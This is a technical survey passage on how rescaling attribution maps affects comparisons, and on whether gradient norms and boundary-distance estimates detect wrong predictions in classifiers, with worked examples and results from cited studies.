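Benchmarks rescale for a similar reason. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, one convolutional and seven based on or including transformers. They took the absolute value of every score and then min–max scaled each map. They did this because the methods' scales differ enormously, because gradient methods give signed scores while Grad-CAM and its relatives give only positive ones, and because they wanted the benchmark to assess where the attribution falls.

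For that purpose, discarding the overall size is reasonable, but the other two steps can affect the results. One of the benchmark's measures is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the object's outline. Suppose a map has four pixels with scores 4, 2, 2 and 2, and the object covers only the first. The share is 4/10. Subtracting the minimum turns the scores into 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the share becomes 1. The subtraction changes nothing if the lowest score is already zero, which is often true of Grad-CAM maps. Dividing by the sum instead would never change the share.

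Taking absolute values can reverse a conclusion. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites an example from a check that compares heatmaps before and after randomising a network's weights. Integrated Gradients fails this check with absolute scores but passes with signed ones.

Some quality measures, such as Magnitude Aligned Scoring, take the size of scores into account, but only within a single map. Magnitude Aligned Scoring removes pixels in order of attribution and, at each step, compares the share of attribution removed so far with the share of the model's response lost. Suppose an image has two pixels, and removing the first lowers the model's response by 90%. An attribution of (0.9, 0.1) matches this exactly. An attribution of (0.6, 0.4) puts the pixels in the same order, so it gets the same deletion score, but Magnitude Aligned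 Scoring penalises it because its first share is off by 0.3.

Multiplying (0.9, 0.1) by 100 changes neither share, so the score stays the same. An attribution method could therefore score perfectly on every image even if the overall size of its attributions varied at random between images. Despite its name, the measure does not test whether attribution magnitude is comparable across cases.

### Comparing models

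Binder and colleagues object to dividing by the maximum when comparing maps from different models. The maximum depends on a single pixel, so it varies more than statistics that use the whole map, and it tends to grow with the number of pixels. As a rough illustration, if the 50,176 values in a 224 × 224 map are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the maximum typically varies by about 6% from one map to the next, the 99th percentile by 0.7% and the root mean square by 0.3%. Attribution maps often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which makes the maximum even less stable.

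That instability distorts comparisons. Suppose randomising part of a network changes a map from (1, 0.8, 0.6) to (2, 0.8, 0.6). Dividing each map by its maximum gives (1, 0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0.4, 0.3), so the only pixel that changed appears unchanged, while the other two appear to have halved.

Binder and colleagues therefore divide each map by the root mean square of its scores:

$$\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

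This is L2 scaling multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, so the typical size of a map's scores stays near 1 however many pixels it has. They prefer it to the z-score because zero means "no contribution" in the methods they study, whereas a map's average score has no particular meaning. They also note that scaling a map for viewing and scaling it for comparison are different goals. Dividing by the maximum can work for viewing and still be wrong for comparison.

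The root mean square is more stable, but it still rescales each instance separately, so a comparison of two models that uses it will miss any difference that is purely one of size. For example, Singla and colleagues compare a gradient-based explanation with one that also accounts for the curvature of the loss (the error measure that training minimises). They first rescale both to the same L2 norm, because a constant factor does not affect the picture. They prove that the two explanations are nearly parallel when there are many classes and the model is very confident.

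Their derivation also gives the factor that this rescaling removes. If $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the explanation small, and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the gradient, the second explanation is approximately

$$\frac{2\lambda}{2\lambda - \mu}$$

times as large as the first. With $\lambda = 10$, a curvature of 0 gives a factor of 1 and a curvature of 10 gives a factor of 2. The two heatmaps look the same in both cases, although the loss is flat in one and strongly curved in the other.

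### Keeping only the order

Converting attributions to ranks discards the most information. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use ranks to measure how much fine-grained detail a gradient map contains. They replace each pixel's score with its position in the map's cumulative distribution, so the lowest score becomes almost 0 and the highest becomes 1. This makes their results independent of the gradient's absolute size. They justify this with the intuition that magnitudes are sometimes uninformative and that rankings are easier to interpret.

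That choice is reasonable for comparing the texture of maps from networks that are built differently, because their gradients may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to texture. It is not evidence that magnitudes are uninformative when comparing cases within a single network.

Ranks also amplify noise. If 90% of the pixels have scores close to zero, their ranks still spread over 90% of the range, and tiny changes in the gradient reorder them. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that their transformation is highly sensitive to small variations, and they average over 1,000 images to compensate. For a single prediction, ranks are safest when a user needs only the top few features and their scores are well separated from the rest.

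### Scaling over a set of cases

In a study of barley grains, Tětková and colleagues argue against per-instance scaling. They trained networks to detect two defects, missing husk and a fungal infection called pink fusarium. They say magnitudes from the same attribution method should be comparable across images. But scaling each map by its own maximum gives the strongest pixel in every map the same shade, so all the maps look equally strong even if their original values differ drastically.

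Tětková and colleagues propose dividing all the maps by one number. They prefer the 99th percentile over the whole set to the largest score, because dividing by the largest score lets one extreme map shrink all the others. For example, if 999 maps peak near 1 and one peaks at 50, dividing by 50 reduces the other peaks to about 0.02.

Their argument concerns what a viewer sees. De Santis, Campi and colleagues measured the effect of a similar choice in *Visual-TCAV* (2024). Their method produces heatmaps that show where a network recognises a concept, such as stripes, which the user defines with example images. They scale each map $M$ with two fixed bounds:

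$$\hat M = \frac{\min(\max(M, \ell), u) - \ell}{u - \ell}.$$

The upper bound $u$ is the median high activation over example images that contain the concept, and the lower bound $\ell$ is the same statistic for example images that do not. The high activation for one map is its contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of its squared values divided by the sum of its values. This gives large values more weight than the ordinary mean does. For example, a map with values 4, 1, 1 and 0 has an ordinary mean of 1.5 and a contraharmonic mean of 3.

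To test the bounds, De Santis and colleagues used a network trained on images with small tags stamped on them. For each tag, they made heatmaps for 200 images with the tag and 200 without it, and compared their fixed bounds with per-image min–max scaling:

| | Tag C, fixed bounds | Tag C, per image | Tag T, fixed bounds | Tag T, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, tag present (lower is better) | 0.0449 | 0.0419 | 0.0430 | 0.0447 |
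| Mean activation, tag absent (lower is better) | 0.0028 | 0.4406 | 0.0012 | 0.2668 |

When the tag was present, the two schemes located it about equally well. When it was absent, the average activation with per-image scaling was more than 150 times as high. Per-image scaling always stretches the largest value to 1, even if that value is only background noise. (The researchers set aside a third tag because the network had not reliably learned it.)

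The choice of bounds mattered less. Replacing the contraharmonic mean with the ordinary mean raised the activation for the absent tag C to 0.0337, still far below the per-image figure. The experiment shows that per-image scaling can erase a difference between cases that a user would want to see. It does not show whether large gradients indicate wrong predictions, because these maps measure how strongly a concept activates the network.

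The same framework uses a per-instance scheme for a different output, a number for how much a concept contributed to each class. It first divides the rise in each class's logit above the baseline by the largest such rise among all classes, and scales the class's positive Integrated Gradients scores to sum to that ratio. The class with the largest rise therefore always gets a total of 1, whether its logit rose by 0.2 or by 20. The scaled scores can be used to compare classes for one image, but not to compare the sizes of the logit changes between images.

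Set-wide scaling works only within one model and one attribution method. The constant should come from a fixed reference set, because if a system recalculates it for every batch, the same case will look different depending on the other cases in the batch. The gradient size of the output also needs to be meaningful, so for a multi-class model, the difference between two logits is a better choice than a single logit.

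Dividing all attributions by the same constant doesn't change the ranking of cases by norm, so the norm used as a warning score has the same failure-detection AUROC as it does for the raw attributions. Clipping at a set-wide percentile can change the ranking, because it flattens the largest scores. With a cap of 1, the attributions (3, 2) and (30, 20) both become (1, 1). Computing the norm before clipping avoids this problem.

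### Reporting the norm separately

We can keep a readable per-instance map without losing the size of the attributions by storing the number we divided by and showing it beside the map. In the example at the start of this section, both cases would have the map (1, 0.25, 0, −0.25), with a maximum of 8 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Multiplying the map by that number recovers the original attribution exactly. The same works for L1 and L2 scaling. Min–max scaling needs two numbers, the minimum and the maximum, and the z-score needs the mean and the standard deviation. No single number can undo clipping or ranking.

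The choice of norm affects which cases look extreme. The gradient (3, 0, 0, 0) has a larger maximum than (2, 2, 2, 2), but its L2 norm is 3 against 4 and its L1 norm is 3 against 8. Each norm corresponds to a different kind of small change in the input. To first order, the most that the output can change is:

- $\varepsilon$ times the maximum absolute score, if the changes to all features add up to at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value;
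- $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm, if the input moves a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$;
- $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm, if every feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once.

For tabular data, the norm also depends on the units. Suppose a loan model's logit changes by 0.00002 per dollar of income and by 0.5 per missed payment. The L2 norm of the gradient is then almost exactly 0.5, and the income slope contributes almost nothing to it. If we measure both features in standard deviations, say \$40,000 for income and one missed payment, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.5 and the norm is 0.94. Standardising the features is usually sensible, because otherwise measuring income in dollars rather than thousands of dollars could affect which cases get a warning.

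A raw norm of 0.94 means little to someone reviewing a loan application. A percentile among reference cases, such as "larger than in 96% of validation cases", is easier to interpret. The reviewer can then use the map to see which features the model reacts to, and the percentile to see how strong that reaction is compared with the reference cases.

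## Why would high sensitivity point to a wrong prediction, and when does it not?

High sensitivity suggests a wrong prediction when errors come from small disturbances, such as noise in the input or a slightly misplaced decision boundary. If the logit is steep, a small disturbance can flip the prediction even when the model's confidence is high. Many errors have other causes, and a model can be confidently wrong in a region where its output barely changes.

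### Separating sensitivity from confidence

For a binary classifier with logit $z(x)$, the factor that turns a logit gradient into a probability gradient is the derivative of the sigmoid:

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\cdot\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}} = p(1-p).$$

The norms of the two gradients are therefore related by

$$\lVert\nabla p\rVert = p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla z\rVert.$$

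Only the second factor, the norm of the logit gradient, can provide information beyond confidence, and only if it varies between inputs, which it doesn't in a logistic model.

### The distance to the decision boundary

The logit and its gradient together give an estimate of how far the input is from the decision boundary, where $z = 0$. For a small step $\delta$,

$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + \nabla z\cdot\delta.$$

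Reaching the boundary requires $\nabla z\cdot\delta = -z$. A step of a given length changes the logit most when it runs along the gradient, so the shortest step to the boundary runs along the gradient too. Its length is

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{|z|}{\lVert\nabla z\rVert}.$$

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives the multiclass version, which divides the difference between two logits by the norm of the difference between their gradients. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the same ratio for linear classifiers.

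Now suppose that independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs every feature. If the model is linear around the input, the logit changes by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\nabla z\rVert$. The prediction flips when this change exceeds $|z|$ in the direction of the boundary, which has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|z|}{\sigma\lVert\nabla z\rVert}\right),$$

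where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Three invented cases with $\sigma = 0.5$ show how much the gradient matters:

| | Logit | $p$ | Norm of logit gradient | Norm of probability gradient | Distance | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.105 | 2 | 0.00003 |
| Case 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Case 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 40 | 0.099 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

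Cases 1 and 2 have the same confidence, but noise almost never flips the first and flips the second nearly a third of the time. Case 3 has the highest confidence but is also the most fragile. Its probability gradient has the smallest norm of the three because $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than the logit's slope grows. Dividing the logit's magnitude by its slope, $|z|/\lVert\nabla z\rVert$, is therefore more useful than multiplying the slope by $p(1-p)$, as the probability gradient does.

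The loss gradient has a similar problem. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) uses it to estimate the distance to misclassification. The method takes the smallest loss at which the model is wrong, subtracts the current loss, and divides the result by the norm of the loss gradient. This estimate is meant for small distances. The loss flattens out as confidence grows, so extrapolating from its slope overestimates the distance. For example, if the logit is linear with slope 1 and the predicted class is taken as the label, a logit of 2 gives an estimate of $0.566/0.119 = 4.75$, although the true distance is 2. A logit of 5 gives about 103 instead of 5.

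*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) extends the noise formula to many classes. It uses a multivariate normal distribution that accounts for the angles between boundaries. This is necessary because the same noise may cross several boundaries at once, so the chances of crossing each can't just be added up. The formula is exact for linear models and much faster than simulation. For 50 images and a standard network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, testing 10,000 noisy copies of each image took about 20 minutes on a GPU, and the formula took 2 seconds.

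Random noise is much less likely to change a prediction than a deliberate attack of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves it a distance of about 28. In case 1 the boundary is only 2 away, but the noise almost never pushes the image across it, because nearly all of the movement is at right angles to the gradient.

### From a flipped prediction to a wrong one

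The formula gives the chance that a prediction would change, but a prediction that would change is not necessarily wrong. To treat a high chance of change as a sign of error, we need an assumption about where errors come from.

One possibility is that the input is noisy. Suppose the correct label is that of a clean input, which the model would classify correctly, but we observe a noisy version. The prediction is then wrong exactly when the noise has moved the input across the boundary. If clean inputs are about equally common on both sides nearby, the chance of this is again the flip probability, which is 0.31 in case 2 and 0.00003 in case 1.

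Alternatively, the learned boundary could be slightly misplaced even if the inputs are exact. If it is off by at most 0.5 everywhere, case 1 is safe because it is 2 away from the boundary, while case 2 is at risk because it is only 0.25 away.

If either assumption holds, the gradient norm adds information beyond confidence, because it can separate fragile predictions from stable ones even when all of them have a probability of 0.88. If neither holds, the flip probability may be unrelated to errors. Han and colleagues define robustness relative to the predicted class, so a wrong prediction that does not change under any of the noise counts as perfectly robust.

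### What happens at individual test points

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) examined whether sensitivity is related to errors on single images. They trained fully connected networks on four image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and picked five networks per dataset that fitted the training set perfectly, or almost perfectly for CIFAR-100. For each of 1,000 random test images, they compared the network's loss with the norm of its Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of all the class probabilities.

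The Jacobian norm was predictive of the loss, but the relationship was neither linear nor one-to-one. Points with the highest norms were consistently mostly misclassified across networks, but some misclassified points had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified points. Networks trained with a squared-error loss showed a similar but noisier pattern. Novak and colleagues called the norm promising for estimating confidence.

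They also derived an approximate formula that explains the odd shape. Let $q$ be the probability that the network gives the true class, so that the loss is $-\log q$. If the norms of the logit gradients vary little between classes and between inputs, the norm of the true class's probability gradient is roughly proportional to

$$q(1-q).$$

(The derivation also treats the gradients of different logits as perpendicular.) This quantity is about 0.01 for a correct prediction with $q = 0.99$, rises to 0.25 at $q = 0.5$, and falls back to 0.01 for an error with $q = 0.01$. At a loss of 10, it is 0.000045. The norm is therefore large for uncertain predictions, which are often wrong, but tiny for the most confident errors.

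The formula fitted the measurements well on a CIFAR-10 network, which weakens the case for using sensitivity as a separate warning. If the logit gradients had the same norm everywhere, the Jacobian norm would add no information to the class probabilities. Novak and colleagues also report that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. Their plots compare the norm with the loss, not with confidence, so they can't show whether the norm would be a better warning than confidence.

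Another of their experiments suggests that high sensitivity could also indicate an unfamiliar input, on which the model is more likely to be wrong. They trained a network on MNIST (handwritten digits) 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses passing through three training images. The norm dropped sharply near the training images and was higher between them, where the inputs were unnatural blends of digits. This was again the norm of the probability Jacobian, though, so some of the rise may simply reflect lower confidence on the blends.

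### A large margin does not limit the slope

A classifier can be highly confident at an input and still be arbitrarily sensitive there. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They measure sensitivity by the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the logits per unit of change in the input, over all pairs of points within some radius. For any choice of large margin, small loss and large Lipschitz constant, they show that some classifier has all three at the same point.

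The proof is short. Pick a point $x_0$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, and define two logits:

$$f_1(x) = A - n\,(x - x_0)\cdot u, \qquad f_2(x) = 0.$$

At $x_0$ the margin is $A$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-A})$. Moving a distance $t$ along $u$ lowers the first logit by $nt$, so the Lipschitz constant is at least $n$. We can choose $A$ and $n$ independently. With $A = 10$ and $n = 1000$, the model is 99.995% confident, and the boundary is 0.01 away.

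The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The classifier in the proof is linear, with the same slope everywhere, so ranking its predictions by distance or by confidence gives the same order.

Asante and colleagues list gradients among the "point-wise" measures that miss instability nearby. In their own construction the gradient would reveal it, because its norm at $x_0$ is exactly $n$. A gradient does miss a cliff that starts a short distance away. Their alternative compares the logits for an image and an altered copy with the same label, made by flipping, cropping or erasing parts of the image:

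$$\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert}{\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the copy lies within the chosen radius, this score can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so a high score is real evidence of a steep region. A low score may just mean that the alteration missed the steep direction. A flip can also move an image a long way in pixel terms, in which case the score describes a much wider area than a gradient does.

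They use the score to choose which training images to attack during robustness training, and they don't test it as a way to find errors. Its distribution still gives some idea of how much sensitivity varies. Halfway through one CIFAR-10 training run, the median was 0.22, the 99th percentile was 0.66 and the maximum was 2.8. If ordinary gradient norms vary as much, Novak and colleagues' assumption that the norms are nearly constant is only a rough approximation, and the second factor could add some information.

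### Confident errors in flat regions

Suppose the model gives the wrong class a logit of 6, with a gradient norm of 0.5. The boundary is then 12 away, and the prediction looks safe by every measure discussed so far. The probability gradient is especially misleading because both of its factors are small.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. The study measured how often a network's prediction stayed the same along the entire straight line between a test image and a training image of the predicted class. This share was high for both correctly classified and misclassified test images, across several types of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Many misclassified images therefore lie within a large stable region of the wrong class. This is only indirect evidence that the gradients at those images are small, because the lines are much longer than the small steps a gradient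 describes, and a logit can vary a lot without changing the prediction.

The same work found that networks are insensitive to most directions in the input space. A typical CIFAR-10 network responded appreciably to only 10 to 15 independent directions out of 3,072. An input can move far along any of the others without changing the predicted class, even if the change would matter to a person.

Rare classes are particularly prone to errors that sensitivity misses. On a version of MNIST in which the most common class had 78.6 times as many images as the rarest, the network often misclassified rare digits as more common ones. *Neural Expansion* attributes this to the common classes' regions spreading over most of the input space. A model that mistakes a rare disease for a common one could make the same kind of error, with a confident prediction and a small gradient.

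Adjusting the gradient cannot fix this, because the model really is insensitive there. Flagging these errors requires other information, such as how similar the case is to the training data or what a separately trained model predicts. Collecting more examples of rare classes may prevent some of the errors.

### Label noise

Some errors occur because identical inputs can have different labels. Suppose 70% of patients with identical scans have a disease. The best possible model gives all of them a probability of 0.7 and is wrong 30% of the time. Its logit can be flat in that region, so the gradient norm is zero and the estimated distance to the decision boundary is infinite. Confidence is the right warning here, provided the model's probabilities match observed frequencies.

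Mistakes in the test labels make a good warning score look worse than it is. If the model is right but the label is wrong, the prediction is counted as an error that the score missed. Having several people check the labels before evaluating the score fixes this.

Wrong training labels can increase sensitivity, because a flexible network's output may change sharply to fit them. Novak and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels had larger Jacobian norms than otherwise identical networks trained on the true labels. In *Neural Expansion*, only 17% to 24% of lines kept the same class under random labels, compared with more than 80% on standard datasets. High sensitivity could therefore indicate areas where the model has memorised wrong labels, but using it as a warning would also flag correct predictions in those areas.

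Penalising steep functions during training can reduce memorisation. In a synthetic example from Finlay and colleagues, 10% of the labels were wrong, and a model trained with such a penalty did not fit the wrong labels.

### Feature units and logit temperature

The gradient norm depends on a feature's units but not on its zero point. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two equivalent networks, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Raw gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones.

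Standardising the features makes the norm independent of units, but it implicitly assumes that each feature's noise is proportional to its spread in the population. If we know the measurement errors, we can use them directly. With independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the logit changes by an amount with standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right)^2},$$

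and the chance of a flip is $\Phi(-|z|/s)$. For correlated errors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula becomes $s = \sqrt{\nabla z^\top \Sigma\,\nabla z}$. Han and colleagues include this extension, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) analyses the linear case.

In the earlier loan model, the slopes were 0.00002 per dollar of income and 0.5 per missed payment. If the errors have standard deviations of \$5,000 and 0.2 missed payments, each feature contributes 0.1, and $s$ is 0.14. An applicant with a logit of 0.3 then has a flip probability of 0.017. Measuring income in thousands of dollars makes its slope 1,000 times larger and its error 1,000 times smaller, so its contribution stays the same. A feature recorded without error contributes nothing, however large its slope.

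The scale of the logits is also partly arbitrary. Developers often divide all logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, to make the probabilities match observed accuracy. This doesn't change any predictions, but it also divides every logit gradient by $T$. The ranking by logit-gradient norm stays the same, but a fixed threshold such as "flag anything above 5" flags fewer cases when $T > 1$.

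Temperature scaling can even change how cases rank by the norm of their probability gradients. A case with logit 4 and slope 8 has a norm of 0.14, and one with logit 2 and slope 1.5 has a norm of 0.16. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ changes the norms to 0.42 and 0.15, which reverses the order.

Dividing the logit by its gradient norm fixes this, because $T$ cancels. A similar problem arises if we measure the distance at a hidden layer instead of at the input. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change these distances without changing its classifications, and corrects for this by normalising them by the total variation at that layer.

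### Adding one function to every logit

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes all the logit gradients but none of the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret, who raised this problem, advise against using logit gradients to interpret models. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image network. Modifying the network in this way strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

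Depending on $g$, a network could have very large logit gradients even where its predictions are stable, so a warning score based on those gradients could flag stable predictions. Asante and colleagues' score has the same weakness because it compares raw logits.

The formula for the loss gradient of class $i$ shows why $g$ does not affect it:

$$\nabla\ell_i = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j\,\nabla f_j.$$

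Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient changes the loss gradient by $-\nabla g + \sum_j p_j\nabla g$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. But loss gradients are close to zero for confident predictions, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate them.

Differences between logits avoid both problems. If $t$ is the predicted class, the estimated distance to the nearest boundary is

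$$\min_{j\neq t}\ \frac{f_t(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert\nabla f_t(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\rVert},$$

and $g$ cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. Suppose that three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 2.5 and gradients of (3, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, 2). The distance to the second class is $2/3.16 = 0.63$, and the distance to the third is $2.5/4.12 = 0.61$. The third class is less probable but slightly easier to reach, so using only the top two logits, though cheaper, can miss the closest boundary.

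Srinivas and Fleuret also make a broader argument that adding a small, fast ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. The same is true of a difference of logits, where adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ changes the difference by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10.

Averaging the logit differences over noisy copies of the input before taking the gradient partly fixes this, because it smooths out ripples much finer than the noise. Han and colleagues get more accurate flip probabilities this way than with the plain gradient. About five copies per image were enough for their CIFAR-10 network, but a ripple as fine as the one above would need many more.

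### When the slope at the input misleads

Even without artificial ripples, the distance formula extrapolates from the slope at one point. If the logit is 2 and the slope is 8, the formula gives a distance of 0.25, but the logit may level off at 1 and never reach the boundary in that direction. If the slope is 0.1, the formula gives a distance of 20, but the logit may start to fall steeply only 0.3 away.

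Experiments have found large errors in the formula's distance estimates. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), the formula significantly underestimated the distance except for points closer than 0.01 to the boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the estimate can be much too high or too low. Averages over many points were still about as useful for comparing networks as those from a more accurate method. But a warning score has to rank individual predictions, where the errors don't average out.

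The formula works better on smoother models. Han and colleagues found that their estimates stayed accurate for larger amounts of noise when training had penalised large gradients. For a model that is already trained, we can move the input along the gradient until the prediction flips and measure the distance. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* found this much more accurate than the formula. The closest boundary sometimes lay in another direction, so the measured distance is an upper limit. Once we have a point where the prediction has flipped, halving the interval ten times locates a crossing to within a thousandth of the original interval and takes ten model evaluations.

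## How well do gradient magnitudes detect errors in experiments?

In published experiments, gradient norms detect wrong predictions about as well as the model's confidence does, with little evidence that they do better. Nearly all the detectors below use the gradient with respect to the network's weights, whereas saliency maps use the gradient with respect to the input.

### Input gradients and weight gradients

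An input gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly. A weight gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, measures how the loss on that input would change if the weights changed slightly. Computing the loss requires a label, which is unavailable at test time, so the detectors substitute another target, often the predicted class.

A logistic model with weights $w$ shows how the two gradients are related. If $p$ is the probability of the predicted (positive) class, the loss is $\ell = -\log p$ and

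$$\nabla_x\,\ell = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \nabla_w\,\ell = -(1-p)\,x.$$

Both gradients shrink as confidence grows. But the input gradient multiplies $1-p$ by the model's weights, which are the same for every case, while the weight gradient multiplies it by the input. For the earlier model with weights 3 and 1, the norms are:

| | Input (0.05, 0.05), logit 0.2 | Input (1.25, 1.25), logit 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
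| Input gradient of the loss | 1.42 | 0.021 | 67 |
| Weight gradient of the loss | 0.032 | 0.012 | 2.7 |

The weight gradient falls much less because the second input is 25 times as large as the first. In a deep network, the first layer's weight gradient also depends on the size of the input, so a brighter image can have a larger weight gradient even if the model is no more sensitive to its pixels. Results for weight gradients are therefore only indirect evidence about attribution magnitude.

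### Early detectors of wrong predictions

In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) tested weight gradients on handwritten digits. They computed the gradients with the predicted class as the target and interpreted a large gradient as "re-learning stress", meaning that the network would have to change a lot if its prediction were true. They trained ten small convolutional networks on 60,000 digits each and tested each on 200,000 others.

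The failure-detection AUROC was 0.9778 for the Euclidean norm of the gradient and 0.9782 for the top class probability. Oberdiek and colleagues also trained several types of logistic regression on the entropy of the class probabilities and statistics of the gradient in every layer. The best reached 0.9779, while a small neural network trained on the same statistics reached only 0.946. Gradients gave no measurable improvement over confidence alone on this task, although digit classification leaves little room for improvement.

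The formula for the last layer explains why the scores are so close. Let $h$ be the vector of features that enters the last layer, $p_k$ the probability of class $k$, and $t_k$ the target for that class. The gradient for the weight connecting feature $i$ to class $k$ is $h_i(p_k - t_k)$, so the sum of absolute values over all these weights is

$$\lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_k |p_k - t_k|.$$

When the target is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, the sum of $|p_k - t_k|$ over classes equals $2(1-p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the top probability. The gradient norm is then $2(1-p_{\max})\lVert h\rVert_1$. If the feature norm $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is similar for every image, ranking predictions by gradient norm is almost the same as ranking them by confidence. The gradients of earlier layers also contain this factor, because backpropagation starts from the differences $p_k - t_k$.

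Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, added a step that brings in sensitivity to the input. Their detector works as follows:

1. The network classifies the image.
2. The detector blurs the image slightly and runs the network again.
3. It computes the loss on the blurred image, with the class predicted for the original image as the target.
4. It takes the L1 norm of the weight gradient in each layer.
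5. A logistic regression, trained on examples of correct and incorrect predictions, turns these norms into a probability of error.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.05 on the blurred one. The factor $2(1-p)$ rises from 0.2 to 1.9, and the gradient grows with it. If the probability stays at 0.9, the factor stays at 0.2. GraN therefore partly measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, but only for changes that make the image smoother.

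Lust and Condurache compared GraN with LID, a detector based on distances between an image's internal features and those of 100 training images. They tested both on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photos of house numbers), with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. Some of the errors were the network's ordinary mistakes on test images, some came from added random noise, and others came from adversarial attacks, which alter an image deliberately to change the prediction. The AUROCs for ordinary mistakes, noise and one of the five attacks (Carlini–Wagner) were:

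| Dataset | Ordinary mistakes, GraN | Ordinary mistakes, LID | Noise, GraN | Noise, LID | Attack, GraN | Attack, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.933 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.878 | 0.808 | 0.999 | 0.973 |

On the two harder datasets, GraN beat LID at every task in the table, and it took 0.5% of LID's computing time on CIFAR-10. But it detected this attack far more easily than ordinary mistakes, probably because blurring can undo a carefully tuned disturbance, whereas a network that has learned the wrong thing about an image will often make the same mistake on a blurred copy. A high AUROC on attacked images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch ordinary mistakes.

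The study doesn't compare the gradients with plain confidence, so it can't show whether they were necessary. The probability of the original class on the blurred image would have been an informative baseline, since it captures the same change without backpropagation. Lust and Condurache do report that blurring improved the results but was not essential. The MNIST result for ordinary mistakes is also imprecise, because the network made only about 310 errors and a fifth of them went into the test set.

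### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An input can be unfamiliar without being misclassified, and most errors on ordinary test data involve familiar kinds of input. For example, a blurry 4 that a digit classifier reads as a 9 is familiar but misclassified, while a photo of a cat is unfamiliar and has no correct answer among the ten digits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the top class probability as a simple baseline for detecting both kinds of input, and later work has often not clearly distinguished them.

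The best-known gradient detectors of 2020 and 2021 are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) computed weight gradients using a target that marks every class as correct. No training image has such a label, so even a familiar image produces some gradient. They expected an unfamiliar image to produce more, because the network would also have to learn new features. They passed the squared norm of the gradient for each set of weights to a small trained detector.

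For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.883 for the top probability. It also separated clean CIFAR-10 images from slightly noisy ones with an AUROC above 0.999. But Lee and AlRegib trained the detector on examples from the same unfamiliar datasets that they tested it on, whereas the top probability needs no such examples. The result on noisy images also doesn't establish that the detector finds errors, because the network may classify many of those images correctly.

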